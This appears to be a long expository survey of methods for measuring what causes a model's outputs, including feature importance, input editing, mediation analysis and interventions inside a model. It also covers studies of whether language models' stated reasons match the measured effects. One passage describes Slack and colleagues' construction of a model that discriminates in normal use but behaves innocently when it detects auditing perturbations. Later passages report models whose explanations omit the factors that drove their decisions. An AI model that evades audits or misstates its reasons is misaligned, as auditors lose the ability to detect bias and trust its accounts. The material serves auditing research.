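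Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right method depends on the purpose. They compared two kinds of Shapley values, one that changes features independently of the rest and one that respects the correlations in the data. In their first test, a model predicts whether borrowers will default, and hypothetical applicants lower their risk by moving their highest-ranked features to the average. Predicted risk fell much more when the independent Shapley values set the ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because for this model a feature's independent Shapley value is exactly the change in log-odds from moving that feature to its average.

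In their second test, Chen and colleagues simulated patients' response to a drug as the sum of 40 genes' activity plus noise, using real measurements of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Shapley values that respect correlations also credit genes that the model left out, so they recovered more of the 40 genes than Shapley values based on independent changes. They conclude that independent changes suit most attempts to explain a model, and that changes respecting correlations are suited to learning about the world. Neither test measures how a model behaves on inputs that could not occur.

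### Deleting pixels and masking words

A common way to test whether part of an input matters is to remove it and measure how much the model's accuracy drops. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested how much of that drop occurs because the edited input is unlike the model's training data. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with the average colour. A standard network's accuracy fell from 76.68% on the intact pictures to 0.5% on the edited ones. New copies of the network, trained on pictures edited in the same way, reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels evidently held enough information to classify most of the pictures, so the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on pictures like these.

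The drop cannot be cleanly divided into 13 points from lost information and 63 from the strangeness of the edited inputs, because a retrained network is a different model and may use pixels that the original did not. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and also point out that retraining can hide a feature's importance if another feature carries the same information. In the two-feature example, a model retrained without x₁ would use x₂ and lose no accuracy.

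Hooker and colleagues' own simulation shows how the two methods can measure different things. Only four of its 16 features carry information about the outcome. Deleting the other 12 quickly lowered the accuracy of a linear model trained on all 16, but retrained models lost no accuracy. They treat the first result as a mistake. However, all 16 features share a source of noise, so a least-squares model will generally give the 12 uninformative ones weights that help cancel the noise in the other four. The drop in accuracy correctly showed that the original model used those 12 features, even though retrained models didn't need them.

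Retraining can also reward the wrong explanations. Hooker and colleagues' ROAR benchmark ranks methods for finding important pixels by how far a retrained network's accuracy falls without those pixels. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the maps of important pixels before removing anything. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, probably because it makes the removed pixels clump together. When pixels were removed from photographs of birds without reference to the model, retrained networks were right 71% of the time after losing a random half of the pixels, but only 28% of the time after losing a single random rectangle of the same area.

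The measured effect of removing words from a text depends on how they are removed. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words from the inputs of BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, in five ways, including cutting them out and replacing them with mask tokens or vectors of zeros. On short film reviews, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zeros than with masks. A researcher using either method could report the resulting drop in accuracy as the effect of the missing words.

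To make damaged texts familiar to the model, they added a copy of each training example with most of its words removed. This lowered accuracy on intact texts by an average of 0.7 points and raised it on damaged ones by up to 22.9 points. It also changed how important words appeared to be. In a dataset of yes/no questions about a passage, removing the most important words that a random search could find lowered an ordinary BERT model's confidence by 55.8 points, but lowered the specially trained model's by only 31.6. The remedy is sound for building a model but no use for auditing a finished one, because the extra training produces a different model.

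Masks might cause less trouble in models trained to fill them in. In *How Pre-trained Language Models Capture Factual Knowledge?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) measured average treatment effects in such models. They took sentences from Wikipedia, hid a fact such as the date of Columbus's death, and had the model fill it in with and without certain other words masked. The outcome was 1 if the correct answer came first in the model's ranking, 1/2 if it came second, and so on, with 0 for anything below 100th place. They masked the same number of words each time, and as a control they masked randomly chosen words.

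| Words masked | BERT-base | SpanBERT-large | ALBERT-xxlarge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest to the hidden fact | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Most often found with it | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Those that determine it | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Random | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

Without the control, one would conclude that ALBERT relies considerably on the words that determine the fact, such as "Columbus" and "died". Masking random words did almost as much damage. Some random words are informative, so their effect isn't all due to strangeness, but the sentences were unusual even for these models. With the hidden fact included, about a quarter of the words were masked, compared with 15% of the tokens in BERT's training. The large effect of nearby words is more convincing. SpanBERT's training had it fill in runs of adjacent blanks, and it still shows an effect of 0.37, so unfamiliarity with such runs cannot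 explain most of it. (The masking experiment in do_code used a similar random control for code.)

These models date from 2020 or earlier. Today's chat models were trained on far more varied text, including fragments and typing errors, so a missing word may affect them less. Repeating the retraining experiments on them would be extremely expensive. The paraphrase baseline in *Compared to What?* is affordable, but a fluent paraphrase controls only for sensitivity to rewording. It doesn't control for the oddness of an edited message that describes a pregnant man, because no paraphrase of the original message will be odd in the same way.

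### Predictions far from the data

Permutation importance, a popular measure for models that work with tables of data, shuffles one input column and records how much the model's errors increase. The model produces new outputs from the shuffled data, unlike in the placebo treatment test, often for combinations of input values that never occur.

Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that depends only on x₁, added an irrelevant feature, x₂, that is closely correlated with x₁, and trained random forests on 200 cases. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which bases its prediction on the training cases it groups with the new case. No training case resembles an input with a high x₁ and a low x₂, so some trees use cases where both features are high and others use cases where both are low. The forest's prediction then depends on x₂, so shuffling x₂ makes it seem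 important.

Neural networks had a different problem. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them, and predictions varied between networks much more away from the data than near it. As with the three models in the two-feature example, training determined what the networks did on natural inputs, but their behavior on other inputs depended partly on chance. Two researchers who edit inputs in the same way but use different networks may therefore measure different effects.

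Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, found extreme cases in Boston house price data. Their most accurate model was a regression that included products of pairs of features. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised its mean squared error by about 220. Always guessing the average price would give a mean squared error of only 84, so the model did much worse on the shuffled inputs than a guess that ignored every feature. When the researchers restricted the shuffling to plausible values, the increase fell to 0.72.

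Shapley values for the same model were no more sensible. In one case, they credited the property-tax rate with $448,000 when the model predicted a price of $6,000. The calculation had averaged over made-up combinations of features, including one for which the model predicted a price of minus a million dollars. A random forest trained on the same data showed little distortion. The effect of strange inputs thus depends on the model, and a model that is accurate on natural data can still be vulnerable to them.

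Strange inputs can also hide an effect. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that discriminate in normal use and look innocent under examination. LIME and SHAP are popular explanation methods that alter an input many times and watch the output. Slack and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize the altered inputs, then combined two models:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks natural, and ψ(x) otherwise

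In the main example, f predicts whether a defendant will reoffend from race alone, while ψ uses an irrelevant feature. LIME ranked the irrelevant feature first for every defendant in the test set, and SHAP did so for 84% of them. Yet on natural inputs, the combined model made the same prediction as f every time in the version built to fool LIME and 91% of the time in the version built to fool SHAP. An experimenter who used inputs like LIME's would estimate that race had almost no effect, and the estimate would pass the placebo and random common cause tests.

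The trick works because the altered inputs are easy to spot. LIME adds random noise to every value, so a variable for race that should be 0 or 1 might become 0.4. If an auditor instead changed only the defendant's race in a real record, the result would often look natural, and the discrimination would then show.

### Keeping edits close to natural inputs

The simplest remedy is to look for pairs of real inputs that differ in the feature of interest and in little else. Neither input is edited, so both are natural. The two-feature example has no such pairs, so the researcher at least learns that inputs from normal use cannot answer the question. A large collection of texts may contain some rough matches, but they will also differ in other ways, which reintroduces confounding. Matching can still be worthwhile, since on the LIBERTy benchmark the best method of matching existing texts had a smaller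 error than edits by a language model.

**Conditional resampling** draws new values that fit the rest of the input. It comes in two forms, which answer different questions. One sets the feature of interest and redraws the others to match, and the other leaves the others alone and redraws the feature of interest to match them. The two-feature example gives these results:

| What changes | Model x₁ | Model x₂ | Model x₁ + 5(x₁ − x₂) |
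|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ goes from 0 to 1, x₂ stays | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| x₁ goes from 0 to 1, x₂ redrawn to match | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ redrawn to match x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both forms avoid strange inputs, but neither can distinguish the models. Redrawing x₂ gives x₁ an effect of 1 even in the model that doesn't use it. Chen and colleagues found the same thing in health records for 25,535 people. They trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, and conditional Shapley values assigned some of the credit to body mass index, which was not an input. This can help detect a model that discriminates through proxies, but it doesn't show which inputs the model uses.

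Redrawing the feature of interest has the opposite fault, since it assigns little importance to any feature that the others can predict. In a simulation by Borgonovo and colleagues, five features have equal effects on the outcome, but two are closely correlated with each other. Those two each have a true conditional importance of 0.033, compared with 0.176 for each of the other three. Conditional importance correctly measures what a feature adds to the rest, but it is a poor guide to the effect of changing that feature.

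Resampling also requires a good model of how the features depend on each other. Borgonovo and colleagues first transform each feature so that its values follow a bell curve. They then either predict each feature from the others and shuffle the prediction errors, or generate artificial copies of the features, called knockoffs. They prove that both methods produce realistic data if the dependence between features takes a particular form, the Gaussian copula. Both should then estimate the same importance, but for land zoning in Boston one gave 0.72 and the other 54, so at least one estimate must be badly wrong.

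With text, a language model can fill the gap with plausible words, and one can average over its suggestions. Hase and colleagues tested this as one of five methods and found that it took too much computation to use in training. It also often lowered accuracy by over 10 points more than the best method. They used accuracy to judge how familiar the texts were to the classifier, but accuracy can also fall because a plausible word changes what a sentence means. If "dull" becomes "delightful" in a review, the sentence still reads naturally, but the answer should change.

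**Trimming** keeps only the cases in which both versions of the input are plausible. Before swapping the gender in the medical messages, the researcher would drop those that mention pregnancy. The estimate then applies only to the remaining messages, so a model that treats men and women differently only in the dropped messages will seem unbiased. In the two-feature example, trimming would drop every case.

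Trimming values is riskier than trimming whole cases. Hooker and Mentch consider plotting how the prediction for each case changes with x₁, then averaging only the plausible parts of the curves. If x₁ and x₂ are correlated, the cases that contribute at high values of x₁ are those with a high x₂, so the average mixes the effects of x₁ and x₂. The method also requires estimating which combinations are plausible, which is unreliable when there are many features. Changing a feature only slightly in each case keeps the edited inputs close to the data, but binary features and words can't be changed slightly.

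A classifier trained on a mixture of edited and natural inputs can check whether the edits look natural. If it is tested on new inputs, with equal numbers of each kind, an accuracy near 50% means that it cannot tell them apart. If the edits in the two-feature example flip x₁, a classifier will get every case right, because only the edited inputs have unequal features. Slack and colleagues used such a classifier to deceive auditors, but auditors can use one too. Even a mediocre classifier is a warning sign, because SHAP's explanations began to change once the classifier's F1 score, which is 1 for perfect detection, reached about 0.45.

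The classifier's overall accuracy can hide a few absurd inputs. Suppose that 2% of the edited messages contain a pregnant man and the rest look natural. The best possible classifier would recognize that 2% and label everything else as original, for an accuracy of 51%. Those few messages could still produce most of the estimated effect, so the researcher should read the ones that the classifier is most confident about. High accuracy, in turn, doesn't always indicate a problem. If a language model made the edits, the classifier may recognize them by their punctuation, which might have no influence on the output.

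**Likelihood checks** use a language model to calculate how probable a text is. The log-probability of a text with n tokens is the sum

log P(text) = Σ_i log P(token i | the tokens before it)

The researcher compares the edited texts with a sample of natural ones, usually by average log probability per token, so that length alone doesn't make a text look improbable. This takes no training, but it requires a model that reports the probabilities of its input tokens. The average can also hide a single improbable token. If an edit reduces one token's probability from 0.1 to 0.0001, the sum of the log probabilities falls by 6.9, but in a text of 300 tokens the average falls by only 0.023. Checking individual tokens is better, including those after the edit, because an edit can make a later word improbable. In a message edited to begin "28M", for example, the improbable word is "pregnancy", several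 sentences later.

The probability that a general language model assigns to a text is an imperfect sign of whether the text is strange to the model under study. Rare names and technical terms can lower the probability even when the model under study often receives them, and repetition can raise it. The probability also reflects the text the language model was trained on, which may differ from what users send. A polished letter of complaint, for example, may be very probable and still be unlike anything in a company's inbox.

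## Whether an effect shows the reason for the output

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to score how soon a doctor should see each patient, based on a short written note. A researcher edits the notes of patients with diabetes so that they no longer have it, and the scores fall. The claim that the model gave those patients higher scores because they had diabetes follows only if five premises hold:

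1. The scores changed by more than the model's random variation.
2. The edit changed the diagnosis.
3. Nothing else that the edit changed accounts for the fall.
4. The model responds the same way to the notes it normally receives.
5. The effect runs through the process claimed. Here, that means the model picks up that the patient has diabetes and scores the note accordingly.

| Premise | Checks that bear on it |
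|---|---|
| 1. More than random variation | Repeated runs of the same note, standard errors |
| 2. The named feature changed | Readers who label the edited notes |
| 3. Nothing else accounts for it | Paraphrases and other placebo edits, double rewriting |
| 4. Holds for normal inputs | Natural pairs, likelihood checks, a classifier for edited notes |
| 5. Runs through the claimed process | Edits that separate rival reasons, interventions inside the model |

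The placebo treatment test can help with the first premise, because the spread of the placebo effects shows how large an effect chance alone would produce. However, DoWhy doesn't compare the real estimate with that spread when it calculates the p-value. The random common cause test can show that an estimate is unstable, which also matters before anyone tries to explain the estimate.

Neither test gives direct evidence about the other four premises, because neither uses the notes. Both use only a table with columns for the treatment, the score and perhaps some covariates. If someone replaced all the notes with unrelated text but left the table unchanged, both tests would give the same results.

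### Equal effects with different reasons

Suppose the edit deletes the words "type 2 diabetes, takes metformin" (metformin is a common diabetes drug). Three models could respond in the same way. The diagnosis model adds 0.3 to the score if the patient has diabetes. The drug model adds 0.3 if the note mentions metformin. The combination model adds 0.3 only if both are true.

| Note | Diagnosis model | Drug model | Combination model |
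|---|---|---|---|
| No diabetes, no metformin | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Diabetes, takes metformin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Diabetes, controlled by diet | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| No diabetes, takes metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The researcher's edit compares only the top two rows, so the average treatment effect is 0.30 for all three models. Their refutation tests would also give the same results, because the three tables of labels and scores are identical. The bottom two rows distinguish the models, and the researcher can write realistic notes for them because both describe real kinds of patient.

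These edits don't rule out every rival explanation, and new edits test only the ones somebody has thought of. For example, a model that responds to the word "diabetes" would give the same four scores as the diagnosis model if the first and last notes never use the word. To tell the two models apart, the researcher could try "mother has diabetes", which contains the word without the diagnosis, or "T2DM", an abbreviation that gives the diagnosis without using the word.

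In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) found that the model QwQ-32B chose to interview job candidates 4 percentage points more often when their CVs showed that they spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages. This effect alone didn't show whether the model was favouring people who speak several languages or people who seemed Hispanic. A follow-up experiment suggested that the effect had an ethnic or cultural component beyond a general preference for multilingual candidates.

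### Direct and indirect effects

Doctors who diagnose diabetes often prescribe metformin, so a diagnosis can affect the score directly or by way of the drug. A variable that carries part of an effect in this way is called a mediator. Let Y(x, z) be the score for a patient with diagnosis x (1 for diabetes, 0 for none) and medication z (1 for metformin, 0 for none), and let Z(x) be the medication the patient would take given diagnosis x. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, distinguishes three effects:

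controlled direct effect at z = E[Y(1, z) − Y(0, z)]

natural direct effect = E[Y(1, Z(0)) − Y(0, Z(0))]

natural indirect effect = E[Y(0, Z(1)) − Y(0, Z(0))]

The controlled direct effect changes the diagnosis and gives everyone the same medication. The natural direct effect changes the diagnosis but leaves each patient with the medication they would have taken without diabetes. The natural indirect effect leaves the diagnosis alone and changes the medication to what the patient would have taken with diabetes. If patients take metformin exactly when they have diabetes, the three models give these results:

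| Effect | Diagnosis model | Drug model | Combination model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Controlled direct, without metformin | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Controlled direct, with metformin | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Natural direct | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural indirect | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

The combination model has a total effect of 0.30 but no natural direct or indirect effect. Pearl describes a patient like this, who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and whom the drug helps only in the presence of aspirin. The parts need not add up to the whole when the two causes interact. Pearl proves that

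total effect = natural direct effect − natural indirect effect of the reverse change

In the reverse change, a patient keeps the diabetes but stops taking metformin, and the combination model's score falls by 0.30. The total effect is therefore 0 − (−0.30) = 0.30. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) defines the indirect effect with the treatment present, as E[Y(1, Z(1)) − Y(1, Z(0))]. With that definition, the direct and indirect effects always add up to the total, and the combination model's effect is entirely indirect. A report that gives a share of the effect as "indirect" should state which definition it uses.

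Direct and indirect effects can also cancel out. In a classic example that Pearl repeats, a contraceptive pill is suspected of causing blood clots, but it also prevents pregnancies, which cause clots too. The pill's total effect on clots could be zero even if the suspicion is correct. Similarly, an edit with an average effect of zero may change a feature that the model uses in two opposing ways.

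Natural effects are hard to measure in people, but a researcher who works with notes can simply write the combination that the formula requires.

### Interventions on internal states

Mediators can also be inside the model. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated single neurons and attention heads (components that pass information between words) as mediators between a text and a model's output. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, which is about 93.

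A neuron's indirect effect is the change in the output when the word stays "nurse" but the neuron is set to the value it has when the word is "man". The direct effect is the change when the word becomes "man" but the neuron keeps its "nurse" value. Much of the gender effect passed through a small number of components.

This kind of analysis shows which components of the model carry an effect, but it shows less about what those components represent. Replacing "nurse" with "man" removes a profession as well as specifying a gender, so a neuron that carries the effect could be responding to either change.

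An interchange intervention tests a more specific claim. The researcher proposes an algorithm for the model, such as "determine whether the patient has diabetes, then set the score", and identifies the neurons that supposedly hold the result of the first step. The researcher runs the model on the note about diabetes controlled by diet and copies those neurons' values into a run on a note about a patient without diabetes or metformin. If the algorithm is right, the score should rise from 0.2 to 0.5, while copying the values from the note about polycystic ovary syndrome should leave it at 0.2. Over many swaps, the interchange accuracy measures how closely the model's outputs match the algorithm's.

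Swapping internal states can provide evidence that editing the text cannot, because two models may give the same score for every possible note and still compute it differently. But the swaps may produce a mixture of internal states that never occurs in normal use. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute about this. Critics warned that such interventions could activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied that the resulting explanation still allowed people to predict and control the model.

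Finding a concept inside a model doesn't establish that the model uses it. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) looked for internal features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it first reasoned in writing. Across five language models and four reasoning benchmarks, the two sets of features overlapped substantially. The overlap didn't establish whether the shared features drove the answers, and finding out required intervening on them. Some shared features that did affect the answer may not have appeared in the written reasoning.

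### More than one explanation that fits

Several explanations may each get a perfect score on these internal tests. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If each input is 1 half of the time, independently of the other, each has an average treatment effect of zero, although together they determine the output completely. The network was small enough for the researchers to search it almost exhaustively for explanations.

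They looked for explanations in two ways. First, they searched for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, and found 85 that made no errors. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate such as AND or OR. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total. Second, they started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could be carrying out the steps. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

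As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match between an algorithm and the neurons, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline stopped being significant after four gates.

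These networks are tiny compared with any language model, and models trained on many tasks may allow fewer alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem could be smaller in large models, but argue that someone would have to show this. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out either.

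Several explanations can pass the same tests, and how much this matters depends on the claim. A researcher who wants to know whether a model uses the diagnosis or the word "metformin" doesn't need a unique account of every neuron, as long as all the explanations that pass the tests agree on this point. But a claim that the model computes its score by one particular sequence of steps requires ruling out the other sequences, and a single explanation with perfect interchange accuracy doesn't do so.

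### Why this output occurred

People often want to know why a model gave one particular output. Suppose the hospital's model now answers yes or no to whether a patient should be seen today, and that mentioning diabetes raises the share of yes answers by 30 percentage points on average. One patient's note mentions diabetes, and the model answers yes. The average effect doesn't establish that the mention of diabetes was the reason, because the effect on this note could be zero.

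The researcher should therefore delete the diabetes from this patient's note and run the model again. At temperature zero, this shows what the model would have answered without it. The test can still miss a reason, though. If the note also lists heart failure, and either condition is enough for a yes, deleting only one of them won't change the answer.

At higher temperatures there is a further difficulty. Say the model answers yes to this note 80% of the time, and 50% of the time once the diabetes is removed. How many of the yes answers would have been no without the diabetes? That depends on what happens to the random draw behind each answer:

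| Random draw when the note changes | Share of yes answers that would have been no |
|---|---|
| Stays the same, with low draws giving yes both times | 37.5% |
| Replaced by a new one | 50% |
| Stays the same, with low draws giving yes only with diabetes | 62.5% |

All three assumptions reproduce the 80% and the 50%, so ordinary runs can't show which is right, however many there are. They also give the same average effect. The choice between them matters only for claims about single outputs.

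Chatzi and colleagues and, separately, Ravfogel and colleagues hold the random draw fixed. In their methods, the model picks each token by adding a random number g_k to the log-probability of every candidate k and choosing the largest sum:

token = the k with the largest value of log p_k + g_k

To find the counterfactual output, one changes the prompt and reuses the same random numbers with the new probabilities. In the yes-or-no example, this gives the 37.5% in the top row. The counterfactual output tends to stay close to the original. It can switch to an alternative only if the change multiplied that alternative's probability by a larger factor than the original output's, a property called counterfactual stability.

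Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues for a new draw. On this view, the chance in a language model is part of the model, and no hidden number determines what it would have answered to another prompt. Each token depends on the whole text before it, so once the prompt changes, the original run carries no information about the new one. In symbols, if the model answered y to prompt x, the probability that it would have answered y* to prompt x* is

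P*(y* | y, x, x*) = P(y* | x*)

One just runs the model on the new prompt, which works for any model that people can query. The fixed-draw methods require control over how the model samples its tokens, which commercial providers rarely allow.

Computers generate "random" numbers with a deterministic procedure. Beckers considers treating the model as deterministic for this reason, but rejects the idea because what the model would have answered would then depend on irrelevant details. For example, if the procedure starts from the time of day, the model might have answered differently on Tuesday than on Wednesday.

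Beckers also gives an example in which the two approaches disagree completely. A model outputs a number from 1 to 1,000, all equally likely, whichever of two prompts it gets. Given the first prompt, it returned 1. With a fixed draw, it would certainly have returned 1 to the second prompt too, whereas with a new draw the chance of that is only 1 in 1,000. The prompt doesn't affect the model's probabilities, so the fixed draw gives the more sensible answer to whether the prompt was responsible for the 1. With a new draw, a different output may be due to chance alone.

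But the fixed draw is partly arbitrary too, because many sampling rules satisfy counterfactual stability and they can give different counterfactuals for the same model. In another of Beckers's examples, the probability of one output under the new prompt is 0.40, but the rule above lowers it to 0.35 once the original output is known. Beckers sees nothing in what was observed that justifies this shift.

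Beckers shows that one can impose stability without fixing the draw, by ruling out the excluded outputs and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. In the yes-or-no example, however, this method predicts too many no answers. Of 100 answers to the note with diabetes, half of the 80 yes answers would have been no and all 20 no answers would have stayed no, for a total of 60 no answers. The model gives only 50 when someone actually removes the diabetes from the note. A new draw and the fixed-draw rule both match that 50.

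A researcher can avoid the choice by making a claim about probabilities. They can run both versions of the patient's note many times and show that mentioning diabetes raised the chance of a yes from 50% to 80%. The result applies to this patient, and it requires no assumption about what the same random draw would have produced with the other version.

### Stated reasons and measured effects

Researchers can compare a language model's written explanations of its answers with the effects of editing its inputs. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) did this for three models that are now obsolete. In one example, they asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the woman, now the 54-year-old, in 70%. The explanations often mentioned the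 candidates' ages and skills but never their gender.

Their general method has four steps:

1. A second language model (GPT-4o) lists the concepts in a question, such as the ages or genders of the people in it.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed.
3. The model under study answers each version 50 times and explains its answers. The concept's causal effect is the KL divergence between its answers before and after the edit, averaged over the edits.
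4. GPT-4o judges how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation between this rate and the causal effect across the concepts in a question.

A statistical model pools information across questions to make the estimates less noisy. Matton and colleagues used 30 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and 30 from the medical benchmark MedQA. The scores below are averages over the questions, with 90% credible intervals:

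| | BBQ | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals are too wide to rank the models, but the individual cases are more informative. One BBQ question describes a rich man and a low-income man at a bake sale and asks which is incompetent. All three models usually declined to choose, and the two GPT models' explanations cited the ambiguity of the question. When the researchers removed the mention of wealth, the question was just as ambiguous, but both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had evidently contributed to the refusals. On a medical question, the patient's mental state had the largest effect on Claude's answers, but its explanations never mentioned it.

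A model can also score high when its explanations leave out an important factor. On the bake-sale question, GPT-3.5 scored 0.72, although its explanations almost never mentioned wealth, which had a sizeable effect on its answers.

The causal effects in this study depend on the second and third premises. KL divergence doesn't measure the direction of a change in output, so the effects include any reaction to GPT-4o's rewording, and the study didn't compare them with the effects of a paraphrase. As a result, some concepts the explanations "omitted" may have had a smaller effect than the study suggests.

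Arcuschin and colleagues' study, published in 2026, is larger and takes direction into account. It tests seven models on decisions about job candidates, loans and university admissions, with between 1,336 and 2,500 applications for each task. One language model suggests concepts that might matter and another writes two versions of each application, one that promotes the concept and one that diminishes it. If n₊ applications succeed only in the first version and n₋ only in the second, the effect is

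Δ = (n₊ − n₋) / n

Random reversals tend to cancel in this difference, but side effects that always shift the decision in the same direction do not. The researchers therefore had a language model check the edits for unintended changes, which removed 42% of the proposed concepts. They counted an effect as unstated if the written reasoning cited the concept as a factor in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

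Most of the unstated effects were between 2 and 6 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans 3.7 points more often for applicants with a minority religion, and its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. All the unstated gender effects favoured women, and all the unstated racial and ethnic effects favoured minorities. To test the method, the researchers instructed a model to apply a bias and either hide or state it. The method detected 85% of the hidden biases and flagged none of the stated biases as hidden.

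About a third of the reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, which is odd for effects that passed a stricter test. Some edits also produced unlikely applicants, such as a Hindu named Miguel Garcia. The researchers acknowledge that the direction of an effect may partly reflect other features of the applications.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) started with the models' stated reasons instead. Six models answered 150 MedQA questions and cited clinical concepts as reasons for each answer. The researchers deleted one cited concept at a time from the question. The answer changed only 23.3% of the time, so they concluded that most of the cited concepts were not causally necessary.

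A concept can matter without being necessary, as with the patient who has both diabetes and heart failure. It is also unclear whether deleting the concept caused the changes in the answers. Bolla and colleagues also paraphrased the questions, and by their figures this changed about 22% of the answers, though rewording a whole question is a stronger edit than deleting one concept. Deletions changed the answer more often when a model was wrong or inconsistent, which they found paradoxical. But a model that is almost evenly split between two answers will often switch by chance, whatever the researcher deletes.

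The same issue affects attempts to train models to give better explanations. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) inserts a factor into the input and trains the model to mention it if and only if the decision changes. If decisions are partly random, some will change by chance, and the training will reward the model for citing a factor that had no influence.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that edits like Matton and colleagues' change only one concept at a time and can create medically inconsistent patients. They use pairs of real records that differ in at most two features. A second model sees the answer to one record and predicts the answer to the other, first without the explanation and then with it. The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

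gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, produced prediction gains of 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation was slightly more useful than one written by a different model that had given the same answer. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predicting model to the wrong answer. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men, explaining that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders of the people at risk, it chose to swerve.

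Using real records avoids strange inputs, but it makes some reasons hard to distinguish. Suppose the drug model explains its scores by citing the patient's diabetes. Nearly all the patients in the hospital's records who take metformin have diabetes, so this explanation would help people predict the scores and would count as informative in the study. It would fail for patients who control their diabetes by diet or take metformin for another condition, but the records may contain few such patients.
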